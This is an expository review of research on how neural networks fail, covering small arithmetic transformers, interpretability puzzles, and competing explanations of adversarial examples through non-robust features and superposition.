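Five-digit adders with two layers made no errors on a million questions when 60 percent of their training data was enriched with rare cases. The researchers studied the inner workings of such networks and derived an exact method of adding from left to right. It gives the carry from each column one of three values: yes if the column adds up to at least 10, no if it adds up to at most 8, and uncertain if it adds up to 9. An uncertain carry takes the value of the carry from the column to its right. In 555 + 446, the hundreds and tens are uncertain and the units are yes, so the carry into the thousands is yes and the answer correctly begins with 1. A program that follows this method made no errors in a million additions.

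An automated search found every part the method requires, in a workable order, in all 27 of the team's accurate networks that can add. In four of them, the researchers also swapped carry information between questions, and only the expected digit of the answer changed. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) found a related split between layers in other small networks. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, and the second determines which columns receive a carry and applies it. A one-layer network has no second stage to combine results from many columns.

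Some of the more accurate networks still make mistakes. One that adds 14-digit numbers fails on 199 questions in a million. Another, which both adds and subtracts, uses a small shortcut in subtraction. It begins to estimate the sign of the answer after reading only the first digit, because an 8 or a 9 there makes a positive answer more likely. Quirke and colleagues observe that this guess is sometimes wrong, which makes a very low loss harder to reach. They do not claim that large language models add in the same way.

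### A formula the network did not learn

In these tasks, the researchers already knew the intended algorithm. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published a one-layer transformer trained on labels from a secret formula and challenged others to recover the formula and explain how the network works. The network takes two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. It is right on 98.6 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and wrong on about 180.

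The secret formula starts with a score of zero and applies four rules in order:

1. Add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, divide by 8, add the remainder and subtract 5.
4. Add 5.5 if x + y is less than 133 and the score is below −3.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. The remainder makes neighbouring values of x behave very differently. For example, when x is 35, the label is 1 for every y, but when x is 36, it is 1 only for y from 42 to 59.

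Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn argued that the network had not learned this function. They first replaced the attention in every head with its average over all pairs, and 92.9 percent of the network's answers stayed the same. With the attention fixed, the neurons receive only the sum of a stored vector for x and a stored vector for y, and two directions in this sum nearly determine the answer. In each direction, x contributes one number and y another, and the network answers 1 only if both totals are above their thresholds. This account fits into four lists of numbers and reproduces about 91.5 percent of the full network's answers.

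Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tested the account by swapping internal values between pairs that the account treats as equivalent, and the full network kept about 94 percent of its answers. They found no equations in the network and concluded that it had memorised the shapes that the labels make on a grid of x and y, filling the gaps by interpolation. Casper accepted the solution with the caveat that it explained the network without recovering the formula.

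A later post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, disputes the idea that the network has no coherent algorithm. It treats each value of x as a row of the grid. In the true labels, every row either has the same label throughout or changes between 0 and 1 once or twice. According to the post, the network learns which pattern each row has and roughly where it changes. Some neurons push the whole row or its right-hand part towards 1, and others push the left-hand or right-hand part towards 0. With four chosen neurons kept and the other 1,020 set to zero, the answers matched the full network's on 98.7 percent of pairs.

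The post also finds that attention plays a role. When all but two heads are fixed at their averages, the match with the original network rises from 92.9 to 98.9 percent. These two heads seem to supply a noisy version of y. After the attention step, a simple statistical model can recover x every time but y only 78 percent of the time. The network's errors fit this well. It makes none in rows of one colour, where y doesn't matter, and tends to make more in rows with two changes than in rows with one.

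The author admits that the explanation may be wrong. High agreement can't settle the question, because the secret formula agrees with the network on 98.6 percent of pairs, and neither side thinks the network computes it. The 98.7 percent match shows that four neurons are nearly enough to produce the answers, but it doesn't prove the explanation of what they do. The author also set a transformer's weights by hand to follow a similar method, and it reproduces the formula's labels perfectly. This shows that a transformer can work that way, but it doesn't show that Casper's does.

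Casper called the case for the new structure compelling, and the two explanations may be partly compatible. The author later suggested that the network might colour rows by a coherent method and use interpolation to find the points of change. On either account, the network learned the image that the formula produces instead of the formula itself. The errors alone would not have shown this, because most of them lie near curved boundaries, where a slightly imprecise version of the formula would also fail.

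### A strange procedure with no known failures

A network can also follow an unexpected procedure without making any errors that reveal it. Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), a puzzle that closed on 31 May 2026, asked participants to explain a transformer with 9,600 weights. The transformer reads a string of ten letters, each from a to j, and outputs how many different letters appear. For the string *bacafabcaa*, the answer is 4. The network has two layers of four attention heads and no other neurons, and it scored 100 percent on held-out strings for every count from 1 to 10.

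The task treats all ten letters alike, so a programmer would probably check for each letter in the same way and add up the results. One solver's analysis, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, instead finds four mechanisms for four groups of letters:

| Letters | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| b | Keeps b separate from the other letters | A head attends to b if it is there, which adds 1 |
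| f | Keeps f mostly separate | Another head attends to f if it is there, which adds 1 |
| a, d, g, h | Copies a record of each letter to later positions | A head reads the record near the end of the string and adds 1 for each letter |
| c, e, i, j | Writes each letter to the position where the answer appears | Each letter weakens a head's attention to the start of the string, which raises the count by 1 |

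The last mechanism counts the letters c, e, i and j by weakening the effect of a marker that pushes the count down. The marker is at the start of every string, and one second-layer head normally attends to it. The strength of that attention depends on how well a vector at the answer position matches the marker. Each of the four letters adds a vector that points almost exactly the other way, which weakens the match and raises the count.

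To test the division into groups, the solver replaced the output of one second-layer head at a time with its average. On strings that contained letters from that head's group, accuracy fell to zero, and the count was too low by about the number of different letters from the group. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent on strings without those letters. This is good evidence that each group depends on its own head, but weaker evidence for the details of each mechanism, which the solver measured separately. For the letters a, d, g and h, for example, accuracy was 100 percent when the solver forced the head to read the last position that holds neither b nor f, and 0.2 percent when the solver forced it to read the first such position.

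This is one solver's account, and others may describe the same network differently. The perfect score also comes from only a sample of the 10¹⁰ possible strings. Each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the network might get a string right and a rearrangement of it wrong. Testing one ordering of each of the 92,378 possible combinations of letters might therefore miss some errors.

If the network is right on all 10 billion strings, its four-part procedure is as correct as the uniform one. A perfect test score doesn't show that a network uses the method a person would expect. The errors of the ten-weight network in *AlgZoo* also don't rule out a recognisable method.

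The solver's measurements suggest looking for a failure in strings with several letters from the group c, e, i and j. The first such letter lowers the match with the start marker from 19.2 to 11.6, and each further one lowers it by only about 2.7, although each must add exactly 1 to the count. The attention mechanism may compensate for these uneven steps, but if it does so imperfectly, the model could miscount these strings.

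## Third view: real patterns in the data that people do not use

The one-layer adder fails on long runs of nines because its procedure leaves out part of the task. On the third view, a network can fail even when it relies on patterns that predict the right answer, both in training and on new inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to tell a cat from a deer. Training rewards an image classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Slightly altering the pixels can reverse the faint patterns and change the classifier's answer without changing what a person sees.

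### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Their definitions are for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. They scale each feature f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the training distribution is above zero, so that f tends to be higher for one class than for the other.
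- A useful feature is robust if this average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image x.
- A useful feature is non-robust if such changes push the average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

An invented example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of each number differs by 0.02 between two classes, with the first class higher in some places and lower in others. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 hides the difference in any single number. But a network can add up all 3,072 numbers with the right signs, which cancels out most of the variation. If the variation is independent from one number to the next, the total identifies the class 99.7 percent of the time. Shifting every number by 0.02 towards the other class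 gives the image that class's pattern, and the same rule is then right only 0.3 percent of the time.

### An experiment with wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat", "deer" and "truck", and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
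2. They chose a wrong target for the training images. In one version, each image got a random class. In the other, it got the next class on the list, so every cat got the target "deer".
3. They changed each image in 100 small steps until the classifier assigned it to the target class. If spread evenly, the largest change they allowed would move each colour value by less than 1 percent of its range.
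4. They labelled the changed image with the target class. To a person, the result is a picture of a cat with the label "deer".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these images only.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger animal photographs in nine groups. The new networks reached these accuracies on the unaltered test images:

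| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The next-class version is more striking because a network that learned from the visible shapes would label every cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The new network chose the correct class 43.7 percent of the time and the next class only 16.2 percent of the time. The tiny changes must therefore have contained something that also distinguishes deer from other things in ordinary photographs.

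A control experiment supports this reading. Adversarial training trains a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, which makes it less likely to use features that small changes can flip. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to compute the changes, the new network gave the correct class only 5.8 percent of the time and the next class 65.5 percent of the time. Without non-robust features to learn from, it learned to match the visible shapes to their wrong labels.

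### Leakage and copying

The result for random targets has a weakness because random labels have no relation to the visible features at first, so even a faint push of those features towards the target class creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019) calculates in *Robust Feature Leakage* that this accounts for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the next-class version does not have this problem, because the visible features there still point firmly to the wrong label. The 43.7 percent is therefore better evidence than the 63.3 percent, although it is lower.

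In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) suggests that the new network might be copying the first one through its labels, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answer that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the second can't be reproducing the first's weights. It may well be copying the first's features, which is what they claim. They give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that label may learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. Copying useless features would not help it classify unaltered photographs.

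Another proposal, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), belongs to the fourth view.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Some adversarial examples do come from flaws in a single network. An ordinary attack changes an image in whatever way makes the target class more likely, which can include adding patterns typical of that class. An attack that changes a network's output from "dog" to "plane" might make the image slightly bluer, for instance, because planes usually appear against the sky. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents an attack that avoids adding such patterns. It searches for a change that makes one network classify the image as "plane" while ten other networks, trained on the same task from different random starts, still classify it as "dog".

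Nakkiran then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8/255 of its range:

| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a freshly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| New network gives the correct class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| New network gives the next class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

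The new attack fools its target almost every time, but the changes it makes to images do not help a network trained on them to recognize real photographs. The failures it causes reveal a quirk of one set of weights.

With the ordinary attack, Nakkiran's new network followed the visible shapes more often than the hidden patterns, whereas the network trained by Ilyas and colleagues did the opposite. Both learned something useful from the hidden patterns, but which of the two a network follows more often seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training.

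Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile pattern in the data to exploit. The images are all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10 percent of the training labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can still classify the images correctly when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels. A change of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

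Engstrom and colleagues accept these examples but say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that Nakkiran's attack even supports their account of transfer, which is when an adversarial example made for one network also fools another. Networks trained on similar data should learn similar patterns, so changes to those patterns should fool many of them. In the original study, adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images. Nakkiran's examples do not transfer, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

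Nakkiran points out a problem with the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all natural images and differs only on altered ones. This function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset has such features by definition. The relabelling experiment is stronger evidence of real patterns in the data than the definition is, because altering images to reverse such a function would add nothing to them that helps a network classify natural images.

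### How common each kind is

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results and then measured how often ordinary attacks produce each kind of example. They trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random initialization. If altering the image barely changes the average output of the four, the attack probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network. If the output changes about as much as it would between natural images of the two classes, the attack probably changed features of the data.

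On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful examples with very small changes were quirks. Once the changes exceeded a certain size, most examples used features of the data. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the two kinds lie on a continuum.

They also applied random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts to the altered images. After an ordinary attack, 95.1 percent of the images kept the target label. After Nakkiran's attack, only 3.9 percent did, and 85.7 percent went back to the correct class. This supports the distinction, because training with such transformations encourages a network to use features that survive them.

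If non-robust features cause fragility, removing them from the training data should make networks more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building a replacement for each training image. They started from an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to the training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on the replacements correctly classified 85.4 percent of unaltered test images and 21.9 percent under attack. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3 and 0 percent, and adversarial training gave 90.8 and 70.9 percent.

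Cleaning the data helped, but much less than adversarial training did. Crawford and colleagues used a different attack and measured only 2.0 percent accuracy for a network trained on cleaned data, compared with 61.6 percent after adversarial training. They found that the cleaned images still contain non-robust features, so the remaining fragility doesn't refute the third view, but nobody has yet confirmed the view by removing these features completely.

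### Correct by the standard of the training data

Training images are labeled "cat" without any indication that ears and whiskers are the proper evidence for a cat. A network that uses a hidden pattern can therefore be following a good procedure by the only standard that training applies. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks that gave up fragile features through adversarial training were between four and five points less accurate on ordinary images. The hidden patterns were also present in CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, where the networks trained on altered images were right 55 percent of the time with random targets and 44 percent with next-class targets.

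On this view, the failure occurs because the adversary breaks the link between the pattern and the label. Making the weights more precise or adding a missing step to the procedure would not prevent it. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes to an image should not matter. They add that an explanation of such a network can't be both faithful and limited to things that people recognise.

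This view is close to the second, as a thought experiment in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (Thesing, Antun and Hansen, 2019) shows. Someone learns the foreign word for "fire truck" from pictures, and every picture of a fire truck has a small blue line in the corner. The learner might conclude that the word means "blue line" and would pass any test in which the lines are still there. Thesing and colleagues call the line a "false structure" and conjecture that image classifiers learn such structures, which are simpler and less stable than the real ones. Whether the line is a shortcut or a useful feature depends on where the learner will use the word.

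In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on five medical image datasets and found accuracy well above chance on all of them. On tissue slides, for example, accuracy was 59 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing. They used only random targets, so leakage of visible features may explain part of the accuracy above chance.

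Their comparison with adversarial training does not depend on the relabelling. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue slides from 89 to 76 percent, but raised it from 25 to 46 percent on slides with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar faults. The same hidden patterns probably improve accuracy on ordinary slides and reduce it on faulty ones, although the faults were artificial and the images only 32 pixels wide.

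A useful feature predicts the label only on average, so it can also mislead a network on natural images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones. Such images would exist for any two networks that make different mistakes, so they don't by themselves show that non-robust features cause the ordinary networks' errors.

### Real features or artefacts

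A pattern can predict a label without being a property of the object in the picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training. They used networks trained on labels to make two sets of images, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly non-robust ones. They then trained new networks on these images in one of four ways, by predicting labels, matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts of images, or removing noise. To compare the results, they trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches with natural images.

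For CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between architectures trained on labels, but poorly between models trained in different ways. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, much like a meaningless mark added to every image of a class.

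The comparison with an added mark is overstated, because the relabelled networks do well on clean test images, which would not contain such a mark. A pattern that separates cats from deer may also be of little use for filling in a missing patch. Still, the experiment shows that non-robust features are much less general than visible ones.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that the usefulness of non-robust features can't settle whether they are real. A lens flare in a photograph helps locate the sun, but it comes from light scattering inside the camera and is not an object in the scene. Some non-robust features may likewise be artefacts of the way deep networks process images, while others may be real properties of objects that people can't perceive. Buckner says that researchers need a theory of how such artefacts arise before they can tell which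 features are real.

People's failure to recognise a feature doesn't by itself make it an error either. Buckner draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that time fits "emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "emeralds are green", so the observations alone can't justify preferring "green". The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that evolution shaped people to notice similarities that had been useful to their ancestors. But if human categories are justified because they are useful, a network's unfamiliar features might be justified in the same way, perhaps in problems such as predicting how proteins fold.

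The existing tests can't distinguish a real feature of the data from an artefact of the networks. If similar networks all produce the same artefact, it could predict labels on new photographs and transfer between networks just as a real feature would. We would expect the poor results under other kinds of training from an artefact, but also from a real property that matters only for telling the classes apart.

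## Fourth view: interference between features that share space

If similar networks all produce the same artefacts, the cause may be how they store information. On the fourth view, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap, and a change in one feature slightly changes the readings of others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once. But an adversary can activate many features a little, and the resulting interference can add up to a wrong answer.

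### Storing more features than dimensions

Researchers call this crowded storage superposition, and they call the false signals interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed how small networks store features this way and suggested a link to adversarial examples.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Let a₁ and a₂ be the features' non-negative strengths, and let the layer hold the single number h = a₁ − a₂. Then ReLU(h) gives a₁ whenever the second feature is absent, and ReLU(−h) gives a₂ whenever the first is absent. Only inputs that contain both features cause errors. If each feature appears independently in one input in 20, both appear in one input in 400.

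Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features x into a narrow layer, h = Wx, and reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of constants. As the features became rarer in the training data, the networks packed more of them into the same space, often in regular shapes, such as a pentagon for five rare features in two dimensions.

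The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions overlap by 0.31 and the others by −0.81. An active feature therefore causes a false reading of 0.31 times its strength in each of its two neighbours, which adding a slightly negative constant can cancel. It also causes negative false readings in the other two features, which ReLU sets to zero.

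Storing features in this way is useful in large networks because they often have to distinguish more outputs than they have dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. The language model Llama 3 8B computes logits for more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 dimensions.

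To read feature j, the next layer takes the dot product of h with the feature's direction vⱼ. If all directions have length 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ),

where the sum covers every other feature i. The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is the interference.

Suppose a target feature overlaps with 20 others by 0.1 each. On an ordinary input, perhaps two of the 20 are active at a strength of 0.5. They add 0.1 to the target's reading, and a constant of −0.1 cancels it. If an adversary raises all 20 by 0.2, they add 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4, and the constant removes only a quarter of that. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and would typically shift the reading by about 0.09.

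*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, by Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis of the AI company Goodfire, uses this mechanism to explain why adversarial changes to images look like noise. The attack works through many features that are unrelated to the target except that they overlap with it. The false readings in one layer feed into the next, where they can cause further interference.

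### More features per dimension, more vulnerability

In a toy network without superposition, the combined weights from the inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε gives an adversary another input through which to change the output. Elhage and colleagues note that unlimited training data might not remove this weakness, because superposition is the best way to reconstruct many rare features from a few dimensions.

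They tested this with attacks a tenth as long as the average input. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Geometry suggests why. For a given length, the best attack on one feature's reading changes each feature in proportion to its overlap with the target. This multiplies the squared error by 1 plus the sum of the squared overlaps with other features, relative to a target with no such overlaps. When n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, this factor averages at least n/m. It is 1.2 for the target feature with 20 overlaps of 0.1, but averages at least 5 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

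Gorton and Lewis used networks of that size, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 of them on data of varying sparsity, from every feature always being active to each being active a tenth of the time. Sparser data led to more features per dimension and more vulnerability. When they repeated the original attack, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

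Varying the sparsity also affects the test inputs, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the effect they report, because ReLU blocks more of the changes when fewer features are active.

With a stronger attack, vulnerability dipped at the point where the features formed pairs with opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example. Gorton and Lewis don't have a full explanation, but they conjecture that some arrangements are easier to exploit than others at the same level of crowding. Part of the reason may be that each feature in an opposite pair overlaps with only one other, and ReLU removes the negative false reading that the overlap causes.

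### Calculating the best attack from the weights

Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which the right answer is known even after an attack. The input contains pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total evidence. The network computes h = Wₑx, which usually has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then the logits W_d h. The researchers recalculated the totals after each attack and counted the attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the right answer did not.

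The best attack from a class s to a class t follows in four steps, where w_s and w_t are the rows of W_d for the two classes:

1. The logit for t minus the logit for s is (w_t − w_s) · h.
2. A change δ in the input changes h by Wₑδ, which adds (w_t − w_s) · Wₑδ to this difference.
3. The added amount is the same as δ · Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).
4. For a δ of fixed length, this dot product is largest when both vectors point the same way, so the best δ is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

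The attack therefore changes each piece of evidence i in proportion to vᵢ · (w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that evidence. In the trained networks, the directions for storing and reading a class are nearly the same. If a third class has a direction perpendicular to those of s and t, the best attack does not change its evidence, but otherwise it may.

A network with three classes and two dimensions shows how interference causes a failure. Suppose the class directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), one of the arrangements the researchers analyse. If the evidence for the three classes totals 0.5, 0.7 and 0, then h is (0.5, 0.7), the logits are 0.5, 0.7 and −0.14, and the network correctly chooses the second class. If the evidence for the third class then rises to 0.2, h becomes (0.64, 0.56) and the logits become 0.64, 0.56 and 0.06. The network now chooses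 the first class, although the second still has the most evidence.

The best attack from the second class to the first is proportional to (1, −1, 1.41), so it changes the evidence for the uninvolved third class the most. If the third direction were (0.71, 0.71) instead, the best attack would be (1, −1, 0). Both networks fit three classes into two dimensions, but the best attack depends on how the class directions are arranged.

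Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks given by the formula with attacks found by a step-by-step search that followed the slope of the loss. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. For random changes, it was 0.

This close match shows that the weights predict the attack, but it does not show that the overlaps make the attack succeed. The logits in this network are a linear function of the input, so the formula gives the slope of the difference between two logits. A search that follows this slope should find nearly the same direction with or without superposition.

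The researchers provide better evidence by changing the amount of crowding. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. Changing the network's answer required changing the right answer too. They also varied the number of classes at two fixed widths and measured accuracy under attack:

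| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Accuracy with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy under attack was 11.1 percent with 8 classes in 2 dimensions and 87.2 percent with 10 classes in 5 dimensions. The number of classes alone can't explain such a large difference, though having more classes might make the task harder, because the largest totals are then likely to be closer together.

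### Why an attack on one network can fool another

Two networks with different weights can have the same overlaps. Suppose the second network's directions are those of the first after a rotation or reflection Q, which preserves all lengths and angles. The best attack on the second network is then (QWₑ)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s). Because QᵀQ is the identity matrix, this equals Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s), the best attack on the first network.

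Stevinson and colleagues then tested what makes networks arrive at the same arrangement. They trained networks from different random starts on three kinds of data and measured how similar the overlaps were and how often an attack on one network worked on another:

| Training data | Similarity of overlaps (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Successful transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each class appears independently | 0.18 | 5% |
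| Evidence appears together for pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Evidence appears together for neighbouring classes in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

Features that often occur together would often interfere with each other if they overlapped in the wrong way, which limits how a network can arrange them well. The more such constraints the data imposes, the fewer good arrangements remain, so networks with different random starts end up more alike.

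Ilyas and colleagues argued that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. In the experiment with independent evidence, all the networks learned the same task from the same kinds of evidence, yet attacks rarely transferred. In this task, networks share weaknesses only if they arrange their features similarly.

The third and fourth views also differ on what makes a feature fragile. On the third view, a pattern is fragile because small changes to the image can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how its direction relates to the directions that decide the network's answer. But both causes could operate in the same network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the networks in the relabelling experiment learned to recognise real photographs because the alterations contained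 interfering combinations of useful features.

### Interference in image classifiers

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches. They inserted a narrow layer before the final layer and varied its width. For each successful attack, they compared two lists of numbers. The first, computed from the class vectors alone, gave the overlap of each class with w_t − w_s. The second measured how strongly the pixel change pushed the network towards each class. They left out the source and target classes because those would match almost automatically.

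In one attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, the change in the pixels also pushed down "horse" and pushed up "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between the two lists was high in narrow layers and fell as the layer widened. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 2/255 of each colour value's range:

| Dimensions for 10 classes | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
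|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the two lists | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The 0.89 is partly due to the layer having only two dimensions. This gives an attack few ways to move an image towards its target, so its side effects on other classes are bound to follow the class vectors fairly closely.

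The last row is more of a problem for the fourth view. Widening the layer removed most of the interference between classes, but the networks remained about as easy to fool. The researchers argue from the same numbers that vulnerability is not just a result of reduced capacity, because accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images did improve with width, from 50.2 to 77.2 percent. That is a reasonable inference, but reducing interference in the final layer still did not protect the networks. Earlier layers may still have plenty of interference, and it is harder to measure there because nobody has a list of the features.

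A classifier can also become crowded without a narrow layer. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, tends to make a network use fewer of its dimensions. In vision transformers with 384 dimensions, the researchers counted how many were needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in the final activations. As they increased the penalty, this number fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. At the lowest penalty, which they also used in the main experiments, interference between classes explains little about the attacks.

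### What adversarial training does to superposition

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, training against attacks should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues found that it did in a brief test, but eliminating superposition took attacks with a norm 80 percent as large as the input's.

Gorton and Lewis trained a second set of their toy networks with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. The average interference between different features was about twice as high in an ordinary network as in a robust one. The features in robust networks kept a very similar arrangement. These networks were also often more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest, so the amount of superposition can't be the only thing that affects robustness.

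*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this result to the third view by proposing that adversarial training might make a network give up fragile features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. Elimadi tested this with 100 features in 20 dimensions, multiplying 30 of them by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

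The exact match is less surprising given the sizes of the attack and the features. The attack was a tenth as long as the average input, whose length is about 1 or more by a rough calculation. No weak feature ever exceeded 0.2, so the attack could swamp any of them. As Elimadi acknowledges, the features are also "non-robust" only in the sense of being weak, since the network rebuilds its input and has no labels to predict. Still, the experiment shows that superposition can fall as a side effect of discarding fragile features, so a fall after adversarial training doesn't prove that overlap caused the vulnerability.

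In real networks, researchers can't count the features directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of candidate features, with only a few active at a time. They applied these autoencoders to versions of ResNet18 trained with different strengths of adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that the activations of robust networks vary in fewer ways, which would also make them easier to rebuild.

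They also found that attacked images activate more of the autoencoders' features. In the last stage of the network, an attack with many small steps raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference would cause an increase, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may also need more features to describe unfamiliar activations.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate the number of "effective features" in a layer. Ten equally active features count as ten, but ten features count as little more than one if a single feature accounts for nearly all the activity. They measured superposition by dividing this estimate by the number of neurons.

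Adversarial training increased the number of effective features on tasks with two classes, in some cases doubling it, but reduced it by up to 60 percent on tasks with ten classes. Networks with little capacity lost features, and those with ample capacity gained them. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the deepest layers ended up with up to four times as many as before. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one with little capacity has to lose some.

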